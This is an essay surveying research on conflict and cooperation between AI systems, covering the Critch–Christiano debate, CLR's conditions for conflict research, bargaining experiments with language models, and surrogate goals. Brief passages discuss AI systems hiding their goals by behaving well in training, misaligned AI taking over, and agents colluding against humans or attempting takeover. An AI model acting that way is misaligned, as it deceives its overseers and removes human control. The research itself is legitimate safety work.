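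In March 2021 Critch followed up with stories in which automated companies come to trade mainly with one another and gradually use up the resources humans need to live. Christiano thought these stories would basically not happen if each system were well aligned with its owner. He wrote that coordination between reasonably aligned AI systems would be very similar to coordination between humans. He also wrote that research on existing institutions was generally worth more than research on computational social choice or multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Clifton's agenda includes multi-agent reinforcement learning as one of its methods.

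Christiano asked why an aligned automated chief executive wouldn't just tell its board that things were going wrong. Critch replied that the board would already have told it to check in less often, because the meetings slowed the company down. The AI might warn that fewer meetings would make its decisions fit the board's wishes less well, but the board would tell it to go ahead. Every board would prefer all the companies to slow down, but none would manage to arrange it.

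In Critch's story, bargaining fails between the companies' boards, and their AI systems obediently carry out the result. This supports his claim that alignment alone may not be enough, but also Christiano's claim that the remedy could be a better institution, such as a rule that binds all the companies. Critch agreed that research on human coordination was valuable but thought Christiano underrated technical work. He cited blockchains, where a technical insight had led to new kinds of binding, transparent agreement.

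In the first of these discussions, Sammy Martin, who later co-wrote the 2022 posts with Clifton, suggested that studying how trained AI agents behave in social dilemmas might reveal a damaging way of coordinating that has no human counterpart, and that a specific regulation could then prevent it. Christiano agreed that it was premature to say AI systems need exactly the same institutions as people. He said he was trying to understand why Critch thought work on coordination was so much more important than work on alignment, even before considering how few people worked on coordination.

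Another answer, which Clifton's agenda suggests, is that human institutions may work poorly for AI systems if those systems can commit themselves in ways that people and states cannot. A court that enforces contracts after a breach is little use against a system that can bind itself irrevocably before anyone else reacts. But if AI systems act slowly enough for courts and regulators to respond in time, Christiano's comparison with humans becomes more convincing.

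Shah thought Critch's stories, and a similar one by Christiano, depended on both a failure of alignment and a failure of human coordination. He thought fixing either would make the stories much less plausible. But his best guess in 2021 was that an additional technical researcher would do more good by working on alignment, though he thought this difference mattered much less than which topic the person found more interesting.

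### When conflict research would make a difference

The three-post series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* turns these disputes into two conditions that must hold for technical work on conflict to add anything to other work on AI. The first is that AI systems don't always avoid conflict by themselves. The second is that intent alignment is either not enough to prevent the conflict or not needed to reduce it.

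Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni limited the question to "unendorsed" conflict, which results from decisions that none of the systems' human principals would approve of after proper reflection. This excludes a war that a ruler knows is unjust but orders anyway and would still approve of on reflection. They excluded such cases to make a fair comparison with alignment research, which is not meant to improve rulers' motives either.

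The first condition can hold because AI systems can't avoid a war they would all prefer to avoid, for example because they can't yet verify each other's promises. It can also hold because war isn't bad for at least one of them. That system might want only to harm its rival, or might prefer punishing it forever to accepting any settlement other than its favourite. Clifton considered such extreme preferences quite unlikely, but thought milder ones could make the other causes of conflict worse.

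In the territorial example, if both sides give the first country a 60% chance of winning, they both prefer any settlement that gives it between 50 and 70 of the 100 at stake to war. If each side is also spiteful, and counts half of whatever the other gets as a loss to itself, war becomes more attractive because it hurts the rival too. Both sides then prefer only settlements between about 57 and 63 to war. The countries could disagree by up to 20 percentage points about who would win and still find a deal without spite, but with this much spite a disagreement of 7 points is enough to prevent one. If each side minds the other's gains as much as it values its own, there is no settlement that both prefer to war.

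The second condition is harder to satisfy. Many causes of conflict look like alignment failures, including spite that nobody wanted. An aligned AI that is unsure what its principal would accept can also ask the principal. In the last of the posts, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in October 2022, Clifton and his co-authors therefore considered cases in which consulting the people in charge would fail to prevent a catastrophic decision.

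Developers might, with the best advice available, adopt a design that later turns out to be unable to make credible promises or reveal information safely. If it is then too late to change the design, even perfectly loyal systems can end up in a war. AI systems might also unintentionally distort what their overseers want, so that asking the overseers no longer helps. Or a catastrophe might cut the overseers off. For example, an AI defending a country whose government has been destroyed may try to do what the government would have wanted, misjudge which peace terms the government would have accepted, and fight on.

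The first scenario is the most convincing because it requires only a mistake that cannot be undone. But advance research helps only if it would have revealed the mistake and the developers would have listened. The third scenario applies only if a catastrophe has already happened, so it is a weaker reason to prioritize this work.

Reducing conflict might not require alignment. Researchers might change a system's training so that it is less likely to become spiteful, even if they cannot give it the goals they want. They would have to do this before the system learns to behave well in training for reasons of its own, because after that its behaviour may no longer reveal its goals and training may no longer change them. If this worked, a misaligned AI might still take over, but it would be less likely to cause suffering through conflict. This matters most to people who think some futures are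 worse than extinction. Clifton admitted in 2021 that reducing conflict after alignment has failed might be harder than preventing the failure.

Even if both conditions hold, conflict research could still be useless. Suppose capable systems would avoid all wars except those caused by spite, which alignment would have prevented. Suppose alignment would prevent all wars except those caused by poor communication, which capable systems would overcome. Each condition would then be true of some wars, but conflict research would have no wars left to prevent. For the research to be useful, both conditions must hold for the same conflict, and researchers must be able to do something about it. Clifton and his co-authors presented their conditions as necessary but did not claim they were sufficient.

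They also conceded that critics were unlikely to dispute that it was logically possible for this work to help. The real disagreements were about how likely and how large different conflicts would be, how much alignment is needed to influence them, and how well particular interventions would work. They compared their posts to early writing on alignment, which had to show that a highly capable AI could have bad goals before researchers turned to the technical reasons to expect that it would. The posts did not estimate the probabilities that the comparison with alignment depends on.

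### Alignment and cooperation as separate quantities

Oliver Sourbut, Lewis Hammond and Harriet Wood formalized part of this argument in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024). In a delegation game, several principals each hand decisions to an AI agent, and the agents interact. Sourbut and colleagues separated problems of control, where an agent fails to act as its principal would like, from problems of cooperation, where the agents fail to work well together. They divided each kind of problem into one of preferences and one of competence, and showed mathematically and in experiments how these four factors determine how well the principals fare.

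The framework supports Clifton's claim that aligning AI systems with their individual principals does not guarantee a good joint outcome. For example, two delivery robots that meet in a narrow doorway may each want exactly what their owner wants and be excellent at delivering parcels, but if neither gives way, both owners lose. Making the robots more loyal would not help. The framework leaves open whether advanced systems would in fact be bad at cooperating, and whether making them more capable in general would also make them better at cooperating. Someone who believes the super-cooperative AGI hypothesis can therefore accept all the mathematics and still expect the cooperation problem to disappear.

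Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), whose lead author is Shah, makes a similar distinction by dividing severe risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks include harms from interactions between several people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour or aligning one system would not have prevented the harm. Shah and colleagues concentrated on technical approaches to misuse and misalignment, so their plan leaves out most of what concerns Clifton. That fits Shah's view in 2020 that other technical work should come first. But by treating structural risks as a separate category, they accepted that some dangers would remain even if each system were aligned.

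## Can research done now reduce conflict between AI systems?

One can accept that conflict needs its own research and still doubt that the research can be useful before the systems exist. Clifton wrote in the Center on Long-Term Risk's March 2021 overview that there is reason for optimism, because preventing only catastrophic conflict should be easier than preventing it and also getting everything else people want from AI.

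Clifton conceded two counterarguments. First, even if the goal is narrow, the best way to reach it may be to work on the broader problems of alignment and cooperation. For example, a general method for giving AI systems the goals their developers intend might remove spite sooner than research on spite would. Second, once alignment has failed, reducing conflict may be harder than preventing the failure would have been. Clifton did not try to rebut either point, but answered that so few people had tried the direct approach that trying it would teach researchers a lot. This is a good reason for exploratory research, but a weaker one for a large programme. He also wrote that no one yet understood CLR's own proposals well enough to say confidently how promising they were.

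### Equilibrium and prior selection

Clifton's April 2020 post on multipolar deployment is an example of the theory he thought researchers could already work on. He treated AI developers as players in a game in which each player's move is the system it deploys. Ideally, the systems would produce an outcome that every developer considers fair, and they would be in equilibrium, meaning that no developer could do better by deploying a different system. The equilibrium selection problem is that a game can have many equilibria, and a system built for one may do very badly against a system built for another.

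Clifton used a repeated game of Chicken with unequal payoffs to show how agents with different standards of fairness can end up in conflict. If the two players take turns winning, the first averages 1.75 per round and the second 0.5. If the second wins twelve rounds for every seven that the first wins, both average about 0.9. The second player might demand even more, because it can hurt the first more than the first can hurt it. Each arrangement is stable if both players follow it and punish departures from it. But two companies could each train "fair" agents that cooperate perfectly with each other and fail disastrously with the other company's agents, because the two groups follow different arrangements. Clifton concluded that studying a system in isolation cannot show whether it will behave safely.

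The prior selection problem concerns an agent's priors, which are its beliefs before it sees the evidence in a particular case. Clifton considered a threat whose target does not know whether the threatener has committed to carrying it out.

In an invented example, the target loses 10 by giving in and 50 if the threatener carries out the threat. The target should give in only if it thinks the threat is more than 20% likely to be real, since 20% of 50 is 10. The threatener believes the target's estimate is 30%, so it expects the target to give in and commits to the threat. But the target's estimate is actually 10%, so it expects to lose only 5 by refusing, and it refuses. The threatener then carries out the threat, which loses the target 50 and gains the threatener nothing.

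In Clifton's model this cannot happen if both sides know that they share the same estimate. If it is 10%, the threatener foresees that the target would refuse and makes no threat. If it is 30%, the target gives in and loses 10. The estimate doesn't have to be accurate to prevent the worst outcome, but it affects who gains, so each side has a reason to argue for a different number. The target would want to understate its estimate, for instance, which is why the two sides can't simply report their estimates and take the average. Clifton suggested that developers agree beforehand on a way to score how well an estimate fits the evidence available to both sides. Their systems would then use the estimate with the best score.

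More evidence won't necessarily make beliefs converge. The Alignment Newsletter summarised another of Clifton's examples, in which someone receives repeated offers to split $10 and rejects any that would leave them with less than $4. They may be building a reputation to get better offers, or they may have committed to refusing unfair ones. Both explanations fit the record perfectly, however long it is, but only the reputation-builder would accept a single final offer of $1.

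The most complete solution would be for developers to build one system together, or several that they have designed to be compatible. Clifton also proposed a less demanding option, in which developers agree only on procedures for the most dangerous encounters. He later developed one such procedure, called collaborative game specification. The systems compare their models of the situation and use a common model to reach a deal. A system refuses to continue if the other's model differs too much from its own, because the other may be lying.

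### The exchange with Shah and Dennis

Rohin Shah at first took Clifton's post to be about developers who all want the same thing. He rewrote his newsletter summary after Clifton explained that the developers' goals would differ and that they would use punishments to enforce their agreement. Shah still preferred to describe the problem more simply, as an agent possibly not knowing who its partner is. He considered mismatched equilibria and priors special cases of this, and thought outcomes should be fairly good if even one agent knows its partner. In the invented example, a threatener that knew the target's real estimate would not have made the threat.

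Clifton pointed out that developers can coordinate so that their systems know the systems they interact with. Shah answered that developers who can do that could just deploy one agent instead of two. Someone replied that a world with many systems might be inevitable, and that it would avoid a single point of failure and a concentration of power. Developers might also agree on some things without settling every situation in advance. For example, rivals who would never build a system together might still agree on how their separate systems should handle a crisis. Shah's objection is therefore strongest against proposals that require complete coordination.

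Shah also worried that talk of priors and equilibria encourages solutions that rely on agents behaving optimally and won't work in real situations. The post contained no theorems, so he saw only one benefit in its formality. Some people expect Bayesian reasoning to solve every problem, and the formality might persuade them that this one would remain. Clifton agreed that this was a major benefit. He also expected the formalism to help researchers find practical methods and notice problems they would otherwise miss, though he would not yet call his own work practical. Another reply was that researchers should make a solution work for ideal agents before trying to make it robust to errors.

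Michael Dennis corrected Shah's claim that two agents can't both have well-defined probabilistic beliefs about each other because each would then need beliefs about itself. Dennis explained that the standard solution in game theory is to specify a set of possible worlds, including what each agent might remember, and work out the agents' beliefs about each other's beliefs from the probabilities each assigns to those worlds. Shah removed the passage. Clifton added that game theorists normally avoid the regress of beliefs about beliefs by giving the agents a common prior, which someone still has to choose. Dennis replied that the beliefs are well defined even without a common prior, as long as the agents agree on what is possible, though a common prior makes them much simpler to analyse.

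### Experiments with trained agents

Dafoe and colleagues promoted multi-agent reinforcement learning as a way to get AI systems to cooperate with one another. In the Alignment Newsletter in 2021, Shah called this plausible but not obvious, and suggested that it might be better to use human judgments to fine-tune a large language model to be cooperative.

CLR was using multi-agent reinforcement learning at the time. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), which Clifton and Dafoe co-authored, tested what happens when developers train agents separately and the agents then meet. In one of its games, two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 and the other 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. Bach gives the higher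 total, Stravinsky gives the more equal result, and tossing a coin to pick one for both players maximises the product of their expected payoffs. There is a case for each of these, but the players get nothing if they act on different ones.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting game with one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained agents typically cooperated. In the concert game and a version of the coin game that left room for disagreement about fairness, they did slightly worse when they shared a standard of fairness and much worse when their standards differed. In the modified coin game, a score of 0 meant that cooperation had failed, and 1 meant that the agents had done as well as possible by at least one standard of fairness. Two agents that both maximised total reward scored 0.82. When the first maximised total reward and the second also gave weight to equality, they scored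 0.12. When they swapped standards, they scored 0.92, so disagreement about fairness was not always harmful. Some agents also treated the other's standard of fairness as cheating and punished it.

Stastny and colleagues then built agents that could switch to a different standard when they detected this kind of disagreement. In the pairing that had scored 0.12, making the second agent flexible raised the score to 0.69, and making the first flexible raised it to 0.91. However, when a flexible agent meets an inflexible one, it switches to the other's standard. This gives each developer a reason to build an inflexible agent and hope that the others build flexible ones.

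These results support Clifton's claim that agents can cooperate well in training and still fail to cooperate with agents they didn't train with. In many of the tests, though, the researchers had given the agents incompatible standards, so the scores don't show how often real developers would choose incompatible ones. The agents were also small neural networks playing simple games with full information about each other's rewards.

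Recent experiments mostly use language models, which can negotiate in words and write programs. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Manning and colleagues (2025) compared language models with 216 people and with statistical agents built for the task. The language models made cautious, generous offers that other language models usually accepted. The statistical agents gained the most overall by making aggressive offers, even though other players often rejected those offers. Language models may therefore be easy to bargain with by default, but developers who want their models to win have a reason to make them bargain more aggressively.

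Cooperation can also depend on how equally the parties value the stakes. In the experiments in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), language-model agents collaborated when their valuations were about equal, but switched suddenly to selfish play as the researchers widened the gap. A test in which the agents value the stakes equally could miss this failure.

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) reports failures in an even simpler setting. Three copies of Qwen3-Next-80B each represented a group. One requested a plan, another chose a single plan to put to the vote, and all three had to approve it. In one game, a failed vote would leave the groups with 41, 42 and 42 points. The second representative requested a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the first put forward one worth 77, 33 and 71. The second voted no, so every group ended up with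 fewer points than the requested plan would have given it.

In all 60 games, the group that stood to lose asked for a plan that would benefit everyone, but the groups agreed on such a plan in only 6. When the proposer also saw how many groups each plan would benefit, the number rose to 31. This is a large gain from a small change, though a plan proposed at random would have benefited everyone about half the time. The failures look like mistakes by the proposer, which a more capable model might avoid. Private information and differences in design can't explain them, because all the payoffs were known and all the agents came from the same model.

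More capable models may not cooperate better in general. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) cites a 2026 benchmark in which models that reasoned better were more likely to defect in games played only once. The benchmark also tested repeated play, reputation, mediators and binding contracts as ways to sustain cooperation.

Other researchers are studying commitment directly. The agents in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) negotiate terms before they start moving or trading, and another language model turns the agreed terms into a structured contract. One aim is to see whether vague wording makes contracts harder to enforce.

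Language models can also play the kind of game Tennenholtz described, in which programs read each other's code. When people submitted programs to a tournament of this kind in 2013, analysing an opponent's code was so error-prone that the top finishers ignored the code. The language models in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) wrote programs that adapted to their opponents' code. A population of models that began with cooperative, deceptive and payoff-maximising aims settled into approximate program equilibria. Researchers can now test what was once mainly a theoretical possibility, although an equilibrium between programs need not be a good outcome.

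### Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are meant to make conflict less harmful when it can't be prevented. Suppose Alice wants Bob's company to leave a market and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the company. Bob can have his AI agent care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 as about stopping the advertisements. If Alice then threatens to burn the money instead, she has the same chance of getting her way at the same cost. But if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob is unharmed.

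Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, including Clifton, tried to give language models a goal of this kind in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026). They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and checked whether a model was equally likely to give in to both. Just telling the model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked much better, and so did a procedure with three separate prompts. In the first, the model checks whether the scenario contains a threat against the surrogate goal. If it does, the model translates that threat into the ordinary one in the second prompt and responds to the translation in the third. The third prompt doesn't mention surrogate goals, so the model can't refuse on the grounds that the threat is harmless.

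The researchers also checked for side effects, using 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1–5% on average, and fine-tuning by about 9%. The experiments used older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3, and the agents could only give in or refuse. The results show that developers can make a model treat two kinds of threat alike. The scheme also requires the threatener to believe this and to choose the harmless threat, which the researchers did not test. If Bob's agent treats both threats exactly alike, Alice has no reason to switch to the harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggested making the agent slightly less likely to give in to the original threat, but this could cause problems with a threatener who ignores surrogate goals.

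A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken. If both drivers dare, each gets −9. If one dares and the other swerves, they get 5 and 1, and if both swerve, each gets 3. Before playing, the drivers can agree to replace every payoff *v* with 0.5*v* + 2.5:

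| Outcome | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The new game has the same strategic structure, so neither driver should have a reason to play it differently, but every outcome is at least as good for both drivers as it was in the original. They can produce the new payoffs by committing to lotteries and payments. For instance, if both choose to dare, they hold a lottery in which they crash only 5 times in 12 and otherwise both swerve. The drivers don't need to agree on who would have won or what would have been fair. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that, in randomly generated games, allowing payments made such improvements substantially larger and more common than earlier methods did.

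The Center on Long-Term Risk's later agenda applies the idea to AI systems that can bind their successors. In its example, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. If it takes time for either to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before they discover that the total is 120%. Each could promise to back down if the demands clash, but it might worry that its rival would exploit this by demanding more. With a safe Pareto improvement, both could keep their demands and agree to settle any clash through a simulated war instead of a real one.

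CLR expects advanced AIs to use such methods by default. It wants to work on them now because early AIs or their developers might accidentally rule them out. For example, a developer might try to prevent misalignment by forbidding its AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed all the humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. CLR plans to test current models for this kind of mistake and share the results with AI companies, but it acknowledges that clear failures may be rare and that evidence from current models may not apply to future ones. Its case for acting now is narrower than Clifton's original one because it depends on early mistakes that later systems could not undo.

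### Harmful side effects

The 60% example also shows how this research could backfire. The two AIs can end up in conflict because they are able to make binding commitments. Such commitments can back threats as well as promises, so progress on them might increase the danger. The Center on Long-Term Risk says this is why it wants to advance cooperative kinds of commitment ahead of others. Safe Pareto improvements are meant to leave each side's demands unchanged, so that neither loses bargaining power and conflict becomes no more likely.

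That may not hold in practice. If conflict becomes less harmful to an agent, it may take more risks and demand more, much as someone with insurance may be less careful. Its rival might foresee this and refuse to take part. CLR's main answer is that an agent should make the same demands whether or not the other side joins the scheme. The other side has to be able to verify this, and CLR lists how to do so among its open problems. Surrogate goals also do nothing to discourage extortion, since Alice is still as likely to get what she wants. They only limit the harm to Bob if she doesn't get it.

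Collusion against humans is a separate worry, and the replies to it are less developed. A safe Pareto improvement protects only the parties to the bargain. In another of CLR's examples, two agents that can't agree on the values of a successor system both attempt a takeover, but one of them forgoes a doomsday device it would otherwise have used. This is better for both agents and probably for everyone else, but the people they are trying to take over from have no say in it.

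Giving each party a veto might help. In an earlier experiment by Ali, three GPT-4.1 agents voted on plans in games where their groups' interests conflicted. Under majority rule they passed 15 of 24 offers, all of which left one group worse off than no deal would have. When all three had to agree, they passed only two, both of which benefited everyone. The veto prevented two agents from gaining by making the third worse off, but they usually reached no agreement, even though every game included a plan that would have benefited all three.
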